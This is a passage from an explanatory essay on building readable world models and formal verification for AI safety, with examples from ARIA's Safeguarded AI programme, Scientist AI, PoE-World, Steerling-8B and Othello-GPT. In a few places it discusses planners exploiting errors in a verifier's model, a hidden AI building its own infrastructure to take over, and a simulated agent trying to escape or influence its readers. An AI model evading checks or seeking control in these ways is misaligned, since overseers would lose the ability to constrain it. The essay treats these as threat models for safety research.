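| 10 | | | A sound upper bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. Dreamer 4's learned simulator of Minecraft would be at level 1 on the scale for world models. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and parts of self-driving cars, where they know or control the surroundings. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to write much of the model as readable code or to infer it from data. A single system can combine models at different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

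At level 4, a *sound abstraction* is a coarser model that includes every future a more detailed model allows, and possibly some that it doesn't. For example, a model in which a full battery lasts between 40 and 70 minutes is a sound abstraction of the battery's chemistry if the battery never lasts for a shorter or longer time. A plan that is safe in all the futures of the coarse model is therefore also safe in the detailed one. The disadvantage is that the verifier will reject some safe plans, such as a 45-minute cleaning run when this particular battery always lasts an hour.

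Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough for most specifications. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics alone, so people would have to get those facts from measurements.

The specification has to define terms such as "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an action causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default level and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a care robot brings a patient's medicine late, leaving the patient with a utility of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, when delivering it on time would have led to 0.8. The delay caused harm if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.4. Someone has to choose the default and assign the utilities, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge would be very difficult in a complex world model.

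They also require that a specification can be satisfied completely, at least in theory. A robot told to "keep the chance of a fall below one in a million" can reach a point where it has done enough, but a robot told to "make the house as safe as possible" could go on forever. An easily measured proxy for harm is also risky, because a strong planner may find actions that satisfy the proxy and still hurt people. Sometimes the whole system is easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers can formally define a collision, but nobody can formally define what it means for a network to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

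### Uncertainty inside and outside the model

People often don't know the probabilities, so the model returns a *credal set*, which contains every probability distribution the designers consider possible. A policy passes only if it meets the specification under all of them.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works on an upper floor where the residents sometimes leave the stair gate open. The designers don't know how often, but they are confident that it is open on between 0.1% and 1% of cleaning runs. The robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling down the stairs if the gate is open, and cannot fall if it is closed. The chance of a fall on a given run is then between one in ten million and one in a million. The verifier has to use the worst case, so it certifies an upper bound of one in a million.

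Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in a similar way. They doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The world model can instead list the actions a resident might take, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier can accept a policy only if it is safe whichever of them the resident takes. But if the list includes everything a person could physically do, few useful policies will pass.

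The proof applies only if the model is right. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model omits something relevant, such as the possibility that a resident has taped over the sensor that detects the stairs. The proof puts no limit on the danger in that case, so the designers must allow for a fall being certain. The overall bound is

P(fall) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.010001

or about 1%, which is 10,000 times the bound inside the model. A better proof would barely change this. If the designers lowered the bound inside the model to one in a billion, the overall figure would still be about 1%. They would have to make it less likely that the model omits something, or show that the robot would probably be safe even then. The 1% is not something they can prove from within the model, and they would have to estimate it by testing the model against the world.

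For policies that run over many steps, Dalrymple and colleagues give a related formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.01%, this lower bound is about 99% after 100 steps, 90% after 1,000 and 37% after 10,000. Approving a policy for a short period therefore gives a much stronger guarantee than approving it indefinitely.

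Both calculations become too optimistic if the search favours policies that exploit errors in the model. The commenter who described the strawberry task notes that whatever finds the policy puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. An error rate that designers measured on ordinary plans could be far too low for the plan the AI selects.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. The programme's founding document was ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024), and its first director was Dalrymple. The programme planned to build a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to keep other AI agents within agreed limits. ARIA wanted AI to have quantitative safety guarantees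 like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. Researchers in "Scaffolding" would develop a common language for world models and specifications, and a platform that checks proofs. Those in "Machine Learning" would use frontier AI to help experts write the models and to train autonomous systems that the platform could verify. Teams in "Applications" would use the gatekeeper in a safety-critical setting, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. In August 2024, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) turned the machine-learning area into a single large award and added the objective of developing AI that estimates conditional probabilities with respect to a world model. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, up to five teams received funding for three and a half months to write full proposals for the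 next phase.

On 28 November 2025 ARIA announced that it had cancelled that phase. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help, and that he would probably have selected no team. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer shortly before applications closed, the officer suggested stopping at once. The £18 million for machine learning went to the tools instead. Dalrymple also widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents.

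ARIA then cancelled a planned second round for power grids, supply chains and similar physical systems and decided to move the programme's focus to cybersecurity, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The original aim had been to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that is much less risky than a general-purpose chat interface. ARIA concluded that progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple then became a technical adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, who had been its technical specialist since before it began, took over as director.

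The second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives two reasons for the new direction. AI had progressed rapidly, and a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now has two technical areas, tools and applications. It aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce software and designs with proofs of correctness. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

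The planned toolkit would include a common mathematical framework for combining different kinds of model, from differential equations to neural networks. A database would store models and proofs together, and could reject any change without a valid proof. Other teams are working on ways for a few people to direct and audit the work of many AI agents. Ammann says most of this has yet to be delivered. ARIA has also given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. In an earlier project, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

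ARIA's stated reasons for the redirection concern the speed of AI progress and the prospects for adoption, not any difficulty in writing world models or finding proofs. ARIA also dropped the second round of physical applications before any team could show whether a gatekeeper can run a grid or a supply chain, so the programme has not settled whether its supporters or its critics are right.

The new focus, cybersecurity, is a much easier test of the approach, because a program's behaviour follows from its code and people can often state precisely what it should do. The US defence research agency DARPA showed in an earlier programme that formally verified components could withstand sustained attacks by security testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can make such work cheaper, but would reveal little about whether people can write accurate models of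 an economy or a human body. For subjects such as climate and epidemiology, Ammann suggests that the programme may need to verify that a model is consistent instead of correct, though a consistent model can still be wrong about the world.

### The dispute over feasibility

Seth Herd, who favours selecting an AI's goal from the concepts it has already learned, thinks the kind of physics simulation Dalrymple has in mind is wildly unrealistic. Dickson (2024) argues against it in detail in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He objects that proofs are about systems of symbols, whereas safety depends on what happens in the physical world.

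His main example is the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to prove that certain flaws in the lander's code would not make its software fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself, and a short circuit could still have made the software fail. Around half of all Mars missions have failed, and in an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounted for only about 20% of the risk.

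The defenders claim that a proof removes this kind of risk only if the world model covers it. Their definition also allows an upper bound on the probability of failure, while Dickson thinks they promise a failure rate of zero. But he is right that a guarantee about the model becomes an estimate once people apply it to the world, as the 1% does in the vacuum cleaner example.

Dickson also thinks the most serious threats are too complicated to model. He argues that to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, researchers would have to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, which has two billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need to know the body's initial state. A team at Google spent years mapping about a millionth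 of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says the proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

One commenter replies that Dickson attacks a task nobody needs to solve, because a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens would be useful and would not require a simulation of the human body. The reply works for this example, which Dalrymple and colleagues give, but they also propose an AI that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a conservative bound. A list of known pathogens is not enough for that, because a dangerous sequence might be new.

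The defenders could use over-approximation here, treating every sequence as dangerous unless the model shows it is harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of caution in general. It would make the guarantee easier to obtain, but medical researchers would have little use for a machine that rejects most new sequences, and would have a reason to buy a less restrictive one.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defends the approach in the comments on Dickson's post. He points out that a proof doesn't have to follow a system through time. For example, one can prove that the total energy of a weight bouncing on an ideal spring stays constant, which limits how far the weight can move. Another commenter doubts that such neat laws exist for a system as complex as a mind built from neural networks. Omohundro agrees that an intelligent system's behaviour is hard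 to predict in detail, but he thinks people can constrain it and prove that it stays within those constraints. He would also design systems to be easy to verify, so that nobody has to prove anything about an arbitrary machine.

He gives bridges as an example of how well this can work. Engineers have precise rules for building them, and an AI could prove that its design follows every rule. The proof would be valuable, but it would show only that the design follows the rules. People trust the rules because of long experience with bridges and their materials, and they have no comparable experience with superhuman AI.

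Omohundro also argues that physics is complete enough for the purpose, because the known laws cover everything that happens on Earth outside extreme conditions. A sceptical commenter replies that nobody can use those laws to calculate how water freezes under pressure without relying on observations of freezing water. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, fluids and semiconductors, and build in large safety margins where the approximations fail. So even if the laws are complete, a level 4 world model would require a proof that each approximation is sound, and many currently rely on measurements.

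Another problem arises even when the program's surroundings are also software. A commenter who supports formally verified code accepts that people could prove that a program does what they want, but proving that it does no damage elsewhere is much harder. For example, a sequence of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover every system the program might contact and every way each could fail. The commenter knows of no technique that comes close, and expects biology to be far harder.

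In reply to another question, Omohundro describes the much more limited aim of protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. A proof can show that a certain kind of attacker cannot extract a cryptographic key, and it doesn't require predicting what the attacker will try. One commenter observes that an AI that wanted to take over could still build its own infrastructure in a hidden location. Omohundro thinks this could be a huge problem and hopes that networks of verified sensors would help people detect hidden AIs.

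People also need to know that a proof applies to the machine they are using. Dickson notes that a synthesiser may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden circuit that its proof does not cover, and that the user of an online chatbot cannot see which system is answering. He expects guarantees to require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. Ammann's thesis lists matching proofs to real systems among the problems that still need work.

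Much of the dispute is about how far AI can help. In *Provably Safe AI*, another talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned the learned algorithm into ordinary code, and the researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. Omohundro expects AI to do similar work on a large scale by translating textbooks and engineering manuals into formal models.

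Dickson agrees that AI will probably make proofs easier to find. He is much less hopeful about models and specifications, because human experts have already spent millions of hours on the underlying science and an AI at their level would only add more hours. He concludes that only a superintelligence could help decisively, and that by then it would be too late. His argument depends on AI labour adding to human effort only gradually. Ammann starts from the opposite premise, that AI agents can already write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months.

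Both sides expect proofs to become the easy part. Ammann writes that as proof search improves, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. In his 2022 post, davidad was hopeful that people could do this, because Google's code runs to several billion lines and, by his account, at least three people have reviewed each line. He also warned that reviewers would have to understand a formal model themselves rather than rely on a language model's explanation of it, which might be false.

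## Training a system to produce an interpretable model

Experts have to spend time on every part of an exact simulator, whether they write it themselves or review an AI's draft. Designers could leave more of this work to a learning process if they made sure that people could read the result. Researchers have proposed or built systems that produce a program, a set of explicit hypotheses, or a network with a layer of named concepts.

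### Compressing data into a program

In his 2023 essay, Thane Ruthenis considered what people could do with a world model they could read in full. His *Research Agenda*, published in September 2025, is a plan to develop an algorithm that takes in a large body of data and outputs such a model in a symbolic language. Reading the model would still be hard, like learning a huge codebase and a new physics textbook at once, but it wouldn't require solving a philosophical problem first. The model would have no goals. People would search it for knowledge that reduces the danger from AI, such as a complete method for interpreting neural networks or a way to make adults more intelligent. Ruthenis doubts that researchers will learn to align general agents in time, so he wants a tool that lets them avoid the problem.

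His argument is about *description length*, the length of the shortest program that reproduces some data exactly. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner records the positions of ten pieces of furniture on each of 1,000 cleaning runs, using 20 bits per position. A plain list takes 200,000 bits. A shorter description gives the floor plan once, in 200 bits, and then lists the exceptions. If one piece was out of place on each of 50 runs, each exception needs 10 bits to identify the run, 4 for the piece and 20 for its position. The total is 200 + 50 × 34 = 1,900 bits, plus a short program to reconstruct the full list.

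The compressed version contains a floor plan and a record of moved furniture, although nobody programmed the compressor to find either. Ruthenis expects the same to happen on a much larger scale. The shortest description stores nothing twice, so whatever several parts share has to go into a higher-level variable, and whatever several of those variables share has to go into a still higher one. This assumes that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, and therefore that people could recognise the high-level variables.

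A neural network also compresses its training data, but in a format that people can't read. Ruthenis would therefore measure the program's length in a language people know, such as Python. If another language describes the universe more compactly, the program can define that language first, but the definition adds to the program's length. He argues that the shortest definition would introduce new terms in small steps, each simple given the ones before. A reader could trace an unfamiliar term back to ordinary Python and work forwards from there. The program could also define a neural network, but it would have to list every parameter, and a billion 16-bit parameters would add 16 billion bits.

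With enough data, a network that takes 16 billion bits to describe could still shorten the total description by saving more bits elsewhere. Ruthenis rules this out only by assuming that the world has a simple hierarchical structure, so the argument is not independent evidence for that structure. A commenter on a later post in the series raises a related doubt. If the lowest-level laws of physics are very simple, the shortest description of a complete history might consist of those laws and the initial conditions, without concepts such as trees or diamonds. The commenter thinks constant random noise might change this, because high-level structure tends to survive noise.

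Ruthenis takes people as proof that readable world models are possible. Working memory holds very little, yet people understand cells and economies by dividing them into parts, understanding each part, and treating it as a unit. A sceptic replies that much expertise does not work this way. Fluent speakers follow grammatical rules they cannot state, and scientists struggle to explain their taste in research problems. Ruthenis accepts that people can read only part of their own minds, but points out that this part includes everything they consciously know. The sceptic guesses, with huge uncertainty, that a model this readable from a future GPT-10 would be about as useful as an ordinary GPT-6.

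Readability should add only a fixed cost, in Ruthenis's view, because a program in one general-purpose language can run in another with the help of an interpreter. In terms of length,

L_Python(x) ≤ L_other(x) + c

where c is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on the data x. But this limits only the length of the readable program, and finding that program could still take far too long. No algorithm can find the shortest description of arbitrary data, as another commenter notes. Ruthenis replies that his algorithm needs to work only on data with the particular structure he expects. That answers the theorem, but he still has to specify the structure precisely enough for an algorithm to exploit it.

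### Learning the hierarchy

Ruthenis divides the compression task into three subproblems. One of them, *abstraction-learning*, is to find the high-level variables given a suitable set of low-level ones. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* describes an algorithm for this. For every subset of the variables, the algorithm creates a new variable containing the information that all members of the subset share. If a higher-level variable already contains some of this information, the algorithm removes the duplicate. It also deletes any variable left empty.

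For example, a toy shop's stock list would produce variables for "product", "toy", "toy car" and "construction toy". All four would apply to a LEGO car. Each lower variable stores only a correction to the ones above it, so it may mean nothing by itself. Under suitable conditions, the variables are natural latents over the items below them.

Some information is contained in a whole but not in any single part. If two people each flip a fair coin, neither flip alone reveals whether the results match. Ruthenis calls this *synergistic* information, and he needs it because no single atom reveals that it is part of a dog. He adds a variable for each piece of synergistic information and runs the procedure again. This conflicts with the aim of compression, because the two flips contain two bits and the description now takes three. He calls this an "unsolved fatal problem/small inconvenience" and expects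 a simple explanation.

The procedure has other gaps. A set of 100 variables has about 10³⁰ subsets, so a practical version would need a way to guess which subsets matter. Information theorists also have no agreed measure of the information that many variables share. In the agenda, Ruthenis describes the theory of abstraction-learning as well developed and apparently highly tractable, which seems optimistic given the gaps he listed a day later.

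The next subproblem, which Ruthenis calls *truesight*, arises because the same concept can apply to different data at different times. When the vacuum cleaner turns round, pixels that showed the sofa now show a wall. An algorithm therefore cannot tie the sofa to a fixed set of pixels and has to recognise it wherever it appears. Ruthenis says he understands this problem well conceptually but has not yet formalised it.

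*Dataset-assembly* is the least developed subproblem. To learn what a sofa is, the algorithm needs many samples of sofas, but to collect those samples it has to recognise sofas already. It must therefore find useful ways to divide up raw data before it has any concepts. Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas about how to do this, and calls it "basically greenfield".

In 2025 he thought the whole project might take three to five years. He has since given about a 50% chance of finishing the theory within 2027 and an 80% chance of finishing it by the end of 2028. An efficient algorithm would have to come after that, and he accepts that it might require an insight as large as deep learning.

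### Objections to the compression agenda

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suspects that a world model better than a language model's has to come from an agent. Even a topic as narrow as wrinkled shirts offers endless things to investigate, such as theorems in the patterns of the wrinkles or whether a sheep's diet affects how its wool creases. Something has to decide which facts are worth the effort, and Byrnes thinks only a system that wants something can make that choice.

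Ruthenis would leave the choice to people, who could give the algorithm data about the subject they want to understand. He adds that a model need not store every possible idea in advance. People can imagine a triangular light bulb by combining the two concepts when they need to, and the user of a world model could combine its concepts in the same way to design an invention. This argument is most convincing when the user already knows roughly what to look for. Byrnes also worried about inventions that nobody has thought of. The number of possible combinations is enormous, and a person may not be able to search them without help from a capable AI.

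Another commenter, who works on *program induction* (the automated search for programs that fit data), thinks the agenda would require a revolution in that field or even a complete solution to it. Ruthenis answers that a problem that looks impossible with one field's tools can be manageable with another's. He gives the example that before the car, travelling at 120 km/h might have seemed to need a revolution in horse breeding. He plans to use information theory, the theory of natural abstractions and recent advances in deep learning.

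The commenter is not persuaded, because researchers in program induction have used neural networks for years and hierarchical representations for decades. The commenter also asks whether research on natural abstractions has produced any practical algorithm. Ruthenis offers to explain his advantage in private messages because he does not think it wise to describe it in public. The public exchange therefore contains the analogy with horses but no specific method that program induction has overlooked.

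A model of the world also has to predict people and other agents, which may require simulating them. One commenter worries that a simulated agent could suspect it is in a simulation and try to influence whoever reads the output. Ruthenis treats this as one of the main ways the plan could fail. He would avoid data that contains agents where possible, because a model of biology or physics might be enough to develop medical treatments that enhance intelligence. Where the model must represent agents, he expects it to predict their behaviour from high-level summaries instead of simulating them in detail. He also regards an agent's escape from the simulation as a modelling error, which a powerful enough algorithm should be able to correct. The commenter replies that agents have affected nearly all available observations, including by choosing which ones to record, so a model without agents could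 be extremely unreliable.

A further objection cites a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which shows that powerful predictors have to be complex. The commenter who raises it concludes that a model is unlikely to be both powerful and easy to interpret. Ruthenis replies that a complex object can still be easy to navigate. Wikipedia is far too large to hold in mind, but readers can look up one article at a time. He is right that the theorem does not rule this out. However, Wikipedia's editors organised it for readers. Ruthenis's compressor would organise a model to save space, and his argument depends on the unproven assumption that this would also make the model easy to navigate.

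A strong world model would also help someone who wanted to build a dangerous agent. Dreamer 4 learned its policy inside a frozen world model, and the same method could work on the output of Ruthenis's algorithm. Readability could make misuse easier, because anyone with access could find the variable they wanted an agent to pursue. Ruthenis agrees that a sufficiently powerful compression algorithm would have dangerous uses. He would share the details only with people who understand the risk and can keep quiet, as companies do with commercial secrets. The commenter who raised the problem would have expected the early leaders of OpenAI or Anthropic to make similar promises.

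### World models written as code

Some existing systems learn world models that people can read, though only for small environments. They depend on a language model to write the world model as code. In WorldCoder, for example, a language model writes Python functions that define the possible states, the actions, their effects and the reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts WorldCoder, whose language model builds a simulation that a computer runs later, with an ordinary language model used as a world model, which simulates the world itself.

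A language model could write a program that predicts the moves of a robot vacuum cleaner on a floor divided into squares. When the robot drives east from (2, 3) and arrives at (3, 3), the language model writes a rule that adds 1 to the first coordinate. On the next move a sofa blocks the way and the robot stays at (3, 3), although the program predicted (4, 3). The language model receives the failed prediction and changes the rule so that the robot moves only if the next square is free. The system then checks the new program against both moves, and repeats the process until the program reproduces every observed move. A planner can then try out routes in the program, and a person can read it and see, for example, that it has no rule about stairs.

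This approach scales badly if one program has to explain everything at once. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, divided the task among hundreds of small programs, each of which covers one regularity. In a video game, one might specify that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that a player on a platform who presses "left" moves at a velocity of −2. Every program gives a probability distribution over what happens next, and the system multiplies them together:

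p(next | history, action) ∝ p₁(next | history, action)^θ₁ × p₂(next | history, action)^θ₂ × …

The exponent θ is a learned weight, and a larger one gives a program more influence.

Suppose the horizontal velocity can take five values, from −2 to 2. The "left" program has a weight of 1 and assigns 96% to −2 and 1% to each of the others. A second program, for players against a wall, has a weight of 2 and assigns 96% to 0 and 1% to each of the others. For a player at a wall who presses "left", the product for −2 is 0.96 × 0.01² = 0.000096, and for 0 it is 0.01 × 0.96² = 0.009216. The products for the other velocities are negligible, so after normalisation the model gives about a 99% chance that the player doesn't move horizontally. Away from the wall, the second program treats all velocities as equally likely, so the prediction depends only on the "left" program.

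To learn the model, Piriyakulkij and colleagues give a language model short stretches of recorded play and ask it for candidate programs. An optimiser then chooses the program weights that make the recorded play most probable, and the system deletes any program whose weight is too low. The process repeats whenever the agent gathers more experience.

They tested this on the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and on altered versions with rearranged levels or extra objects. The system began with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames of each original game, then practised for at most 3,000 steps. They compared it with WorldCoder and with PPO, a widely used model-free learning method. The Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponents', and a positive score in Montezuma's Revenge means the agent collected a key.

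| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World still lost at Pong by about 12 points, but PPO needed more than a million steps to do better. Only PoE-World collected the key, although the demonstration it learned from didn't show this. Its rules also worked in the altered levels without a new demonstration. PPO needed 200,000 steps in the real game to beat random play when Piriyakulkij and colleagues first trained it inside the learned model, and a million when they didn't. These are strong results for learning from little data, but they cover only two games, and PPO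 played Pong much better with enough practice.

The learned programs can total more than 4,000 lines. People can read each rule, but to predict what the model will do, they also need to know how the weights combine the rules. The model's predictions can also be imprecise, because it might represent a landing as a general downward path rather than with exact physics. It tends to allow more futures than are possible, and the system learns extra constraints to exclude some of them. A safety proof needs a sound abstraction, which must include every possible future, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues do not prove that theirs does.

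PoE-World learns from object positions rather than pixels. A separate program, OCAtari, detects the objects on the screen and supplies their positions, but it was unreliable, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to modify it by hand for each game. Someone has therefore decided what counts as a skull or a ladder before the readable model is learned. For the SmartVault, a rule about "the diamond" would refer to whatever the detector labelled as a diamond. A good replica might receive the same label, so the pointers problem would remain even if people could read the rule perfectly.

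More recent systems relax some of these restrictions. WorldCoder assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result, but *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns a program for an environment with random events, from limited exploration and without human guidance. According to *CASSANDRA* (2026), this system and PoE-World can represent chance only as a choice between discrete outcomes, and nobody had tested either in a complex random environment.

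*Code World Model* (2026) combines readable code with a learned video model. A coding agent writes and revises a program that tracks the state of a visual world, and the video model turns that state into images. People can inspect the state in the code, but the video model is still a neural network.

Code can also generate training data for other networks. Frasch (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, generated many related worlds from one code template and trained language models on sequences of events from them. This improved performance in unseen worlds by up to 29 points, in a model with half a billion parameters, but the gain for the largest model was within the noise. People can read the code, but not what the language model learns from it. Frasch limits the method to domains where people can write down the dynamics, and leaves pixel-based domains to learned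 models.

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) lists exact reproducibility and the possibility of formal verification as advantages of code, and the need to build a separate model for each environment as its main disadvantage. Such systems are therefore a plausible way to draft parts of an exact simulator for a programme such as Safeguarded AI, but they are far from Ruthenis's single model of the world, which would have to find its own objects and relate knowledge from many domains.

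### Hypotheses with probabilities

A program that fits all the data so far may still be wrong, and several programs may fit equally well. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has proposed a design that keeps the alternatives in view. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain observations and answer questions but would not pursue goals in the world. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data. A separate inference part answers questions by weighing the theories:

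P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

where the sum runs over all the theories.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is about to clean an upper floor. One theory, which has a 95% probability, is that its stair sensor works, so the chance of a fall is one in a million. The other is that someone has taped over the sensor, which raises the chance to one in a hundred. The overall chance of a fall is 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.05%, which is about 500 times the chance under the more likely theory alone.

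Bengio and colleagues suggest that such a system could act as a guardrail for other AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action will cause harm. In the example, it would block the cleaning run if the permitted risk were one in 10,000. Guaranteed Safe AI would also consider both theories, but its verifier would certify a bound of 1%, based on the worse one. Scientist AI's answer is less cautious and depends on how probable each theory is. Neither method protects against a possibility the system has not considered.

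Readers could learn more from explicit theories than from a single probability, because they could see why the system rates an action as dangerous, provided the theories are expressed in terms people understand. The 2025 paper sets out a design and a research plan, and Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero the same year to develop it.

### A layer of named concepts

A less radical approach is to train an ordinary network but make one of its layers readable. *Concept bottleneck models*, which date from 2020, first turn an input into a list of human-named concepts and then base the prediction on that list. A model that identifies birds might predict the wing colour and beak shape first, then use them to predict the species. Trainers need labels for the concepts as well as for the answers.

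Guide Labs has applied this idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The company's *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains that no suitable set of concepts existed for such a large amount of text. The company therefore extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. It then trained another model to label passages with these concepts and applied it to over a trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

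Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden tokens. Near the end of the network, just before it chooses a token, the concept layer divides the activations into three parts. One contains the named concepts, another contains about 100,000 concepts that the model developed without labels, and the *residual* contains whatever is left. The score for each possible token is then an exact sum:

score = named concepts + discovered concepts + residual

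For example, a score of 7 for the word "SELECT" might consist of 5 from a concept for database queries, 1.5 from discovered concepts and 0.5 from the residual. The model computes the score by adding these contributions, so the method avoids a weakness of probes, which can find information that the network never uses. Developers can also strengthen or weaken a named concept while the model runs.

Guide Labs reports that it trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, followed by another 150 billion with more code and mathematics. The company says the concept layer accounts for 4% of the model's parameters, and projects that the share would fall below 1% in the largest models. It also reports that the model's average benchmark score was within roughly 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

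The difference in computation makes it hard to tell from the benchmarks how much the concept layer reduces performance. A better test comes from smaller experiments in which Guide Labs trained models with and without the layer, across a thousandfold range of computation. The company found that the layer caused a small, fixed penalty in how quickly models improve with scale. Larger models also predicted the named concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. If independent researchers confirm these results, they would be evidence against the common assumption that interpretable models must fall further behind as they grow.

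Steerling-8B's discovered concepts, which it developed without labels, include British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken text encoding. Researchers interpret a discovered concept by looking at the tokens it promotes most strongly. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) compares these concepts with the named ones. On a coherence score calculated from the model's representations, discovered concepts mostly fell between 0.20 and 0.30 and named ones between 0.35 and 0.45. A language model rated both groups similarly for clarity, usually 7 or 8 out of 10. But it was given only each concept's label and most strongly promoted tokens, so the ratings do not show whether a concept becomes active in the right situations.

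Even a perfectly labelled concept layer would fall far short of a readable world model. The readable sum shows how the concepts contribute to the next token, but not how the earlier layers determine which concepts apply. The named concepts describe the content of passages and don't give rules for what will happen after an action. Their meaning also depends on the labels. If the labelling model marks a passage as being about a safe diamond whenever the writer believes the diamond is safe, Steerling-8B will learn a "safe diamond" concept that tracks the writer's belief instead of the diamond's actual state, just as ELK's human simulator reports what people would believe.

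## Finding the world model inside a trained network

Guide Labs designed a readable layer into its language model before training it. Most networks have no such layer, so anyone who wants to extract a world model from one, or re-aim one of its concepts, has to search for that model or concept after training. Researchers usually train a probe to read some state of the world from the activations. They then change the activations so that the probe's output indicates a different state, and check whether the network behaves as if the world had changed.

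The second step is necessary because a network may encode information without using it, and a probe shows only that the information is encoded. Suppose researchers can use a probe to read the sofa's position from a robot vacuum cleaner's network. If they edit the activations to change the encoded position and the robot swerves around an empty patch of floor, they know the network uses the pattern the probe found. If the robot drives on as before, the network may not use that pattern, or it may hold a second copy of the information that the edit missed.

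### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues carried out both steps on Othello-GPT, a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds which square.

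The network has eight layers and represents each move with 512 numbers per layer. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a sequence of squares, such as E3 or D6, with no board, colours or rules. In new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data.

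They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. On an untrained network they got about 27% wrong, so training seemed to have made little difference. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. But *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a nonlinear probe might compute the board on its own instead of finding it in the network. The same kind of probe got about 25% of squares wrong on an untrained network, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

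For the second step, Li and colleagues gradually adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, for example from a white disc at E6 to a black one. They had to edit several layers in a row, because later layers also draw on information from before the edit and can partly restore the old board. If the new board allowed ten legal moves, they compared these with the network's ten most likely moves. A single wrong move counts as two errors, because the network includes an illegal move and omits a legal one.

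The edits reduced the average from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12. They worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach. Those boards could not have appeared in training, so the network must have computed the legal moves from the edited board.

### "Mine" and "yours"

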